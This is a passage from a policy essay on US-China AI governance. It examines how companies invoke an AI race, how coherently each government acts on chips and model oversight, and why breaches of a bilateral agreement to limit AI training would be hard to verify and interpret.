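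Chinese officials face the same difficulty in interpreting American actions. In July 2025, after the United States reversed a ban on one of Nvidia's chips, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to the Financial Times, some of China's leaders found this insulting, and it contributed to the instructions against buying the chip. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the reversal for ordinary commercial reasons. Lutnick's remark may have expressed a national strategy, or it may have been one official's way of defending the decision.

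### A race that supports any policy

Companies help create the impression that two nations are racing. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use data freely while American companies could not train on copyrighted works, the race for AI would be "effectively over." Nvidia has argued that the United States should sell more chips to China so that the world builds on American technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for selling fewer, to preserve America's lead. Each company cites the same race to support a policy that suits its business or its stated beliefs.

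Anyone making this argument may be right and sincere, but because it supports both selling chips and withholding them, it gives a government little guidance. It mainly makes delay look dangerous. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that Trump put off signing the May draft because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. When Commerce acted against Anthropic, critics in the industry immediately warned that China would benefit.

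Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of China's leaders racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help to start one. China's main AI plan of that year partly supports him, since it was mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services, but it is weaker evidence about what particular Chinese labs want. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, so companies may be racing even if China's government is not.

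Chinese firms also shape their government's language. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced the origins of China's 2022 rules on deepfakes and found that Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, had promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for the technology. Regulators adopted the term in the rules' title.

### The case that both governments know what they are doing

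Someone who thinks this section exaggerates how divided governments are can point to chips. Since October 2022, successive American administrations have restricted sales of advanced chips to China, despite internal arguments about where to draw the line. China has spent years and large sums on making its own. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, then suspended them weeks later, after Xi and Trump agreed on a trade truce.

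The American side of that truce may be the best evidence for central control. Kessler's bureau normally adds foreign companies to its export blacklist on a regular basis. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that the bureau had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Such a long break from the bureau's main routine was probably deliberate. If the White House told the bureau to hold off for the sake of the truce, then a president quietly changed what a large organization did.

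The June episode also looks more coherent from a distance. The government wanted to see powerful models before release, and by August it reportedly had a finished framework and at least two labs that had complied with officials' requests. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. A country can arrive at a policy that nobody designed and then keep it because it works for the people in charge. After that, the rational model may predict the country's behavior quite well.

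Krasner's argument about attention applies to most of these cases. Both governments act coherently when a leader cares about the issue and a few offices can carry out the decision, as with tariffs, blacklists or shipments from a handful of chipmakers. They do much worse when success depends on many organizations behaving well for years without supervision, as it would in an agreement to limit AI development.

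### What can a signature deliver?

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two leaders could agree to this quickly, but keeping the agreement depends on the people who buy software for warning centers and write procedures for missile crews. The leaders' statement contained no instructions for them about what to change.

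Suppose the two countries went further and agreed that no lab would train a model above some size without inspection. In the United States, Commerce's June letter would not cover this, because it governed who could use a model after Anthropic had built it. The executive order would not help either, because it also disclaims any licensing requirement for developing a model. The government would need a new law, or a bold reading of an existing one that somebody would challenge in court. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter that same month.

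China has a similar gap. In both countries, the government has the most practice with controls that apply when a model reaches users. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot from the public, but the 2023 regulation exempts models that a company uses only internally, and an agreement about training would most need to cover those models. Chinese diplomats who signed such an agreement would then have to persuade the economic planners, the industry ministry and several ambitious provinces.

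Breaches would also be hard to interpret. Suppose an agreement covers 12 organizations in one country, and there is a 5% chance each year that the country's leaders order a violation. Each organization might break the rules on its own, through carelessness or ambition. If inspectors find every breach, the chance that the leaders ordered a particular one depends heavily on how well the organizations follow instructions.

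| Yearly chance that each organization breaks the rules on its own | Chance that at least one does | If inspectors find a breach, chance that leaders ordered one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 7% |
| 3% | 31% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 47% |

In the middle row, a government that treated any breach as proof of cheating would be wrong about 85% of the time. Better control of one's own labs prevents violations, and it also gives the other side better evidence of whether the remaining ones are deliberate.

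Negotiators could prepare for this by writing into the agreement which office in each country has the power to stop a training run, and by asking for a demonstration before relying on it. They could also set up a standing body to discuss suspicious events before either side retaliates, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 for their first arms control agreements. Publishing the rules would also help. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on October 13 that the American framework was still secret and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Safeguards cannot reassure a rival that has never seen them, and lab employees who have not seen them cannot easily report violations.
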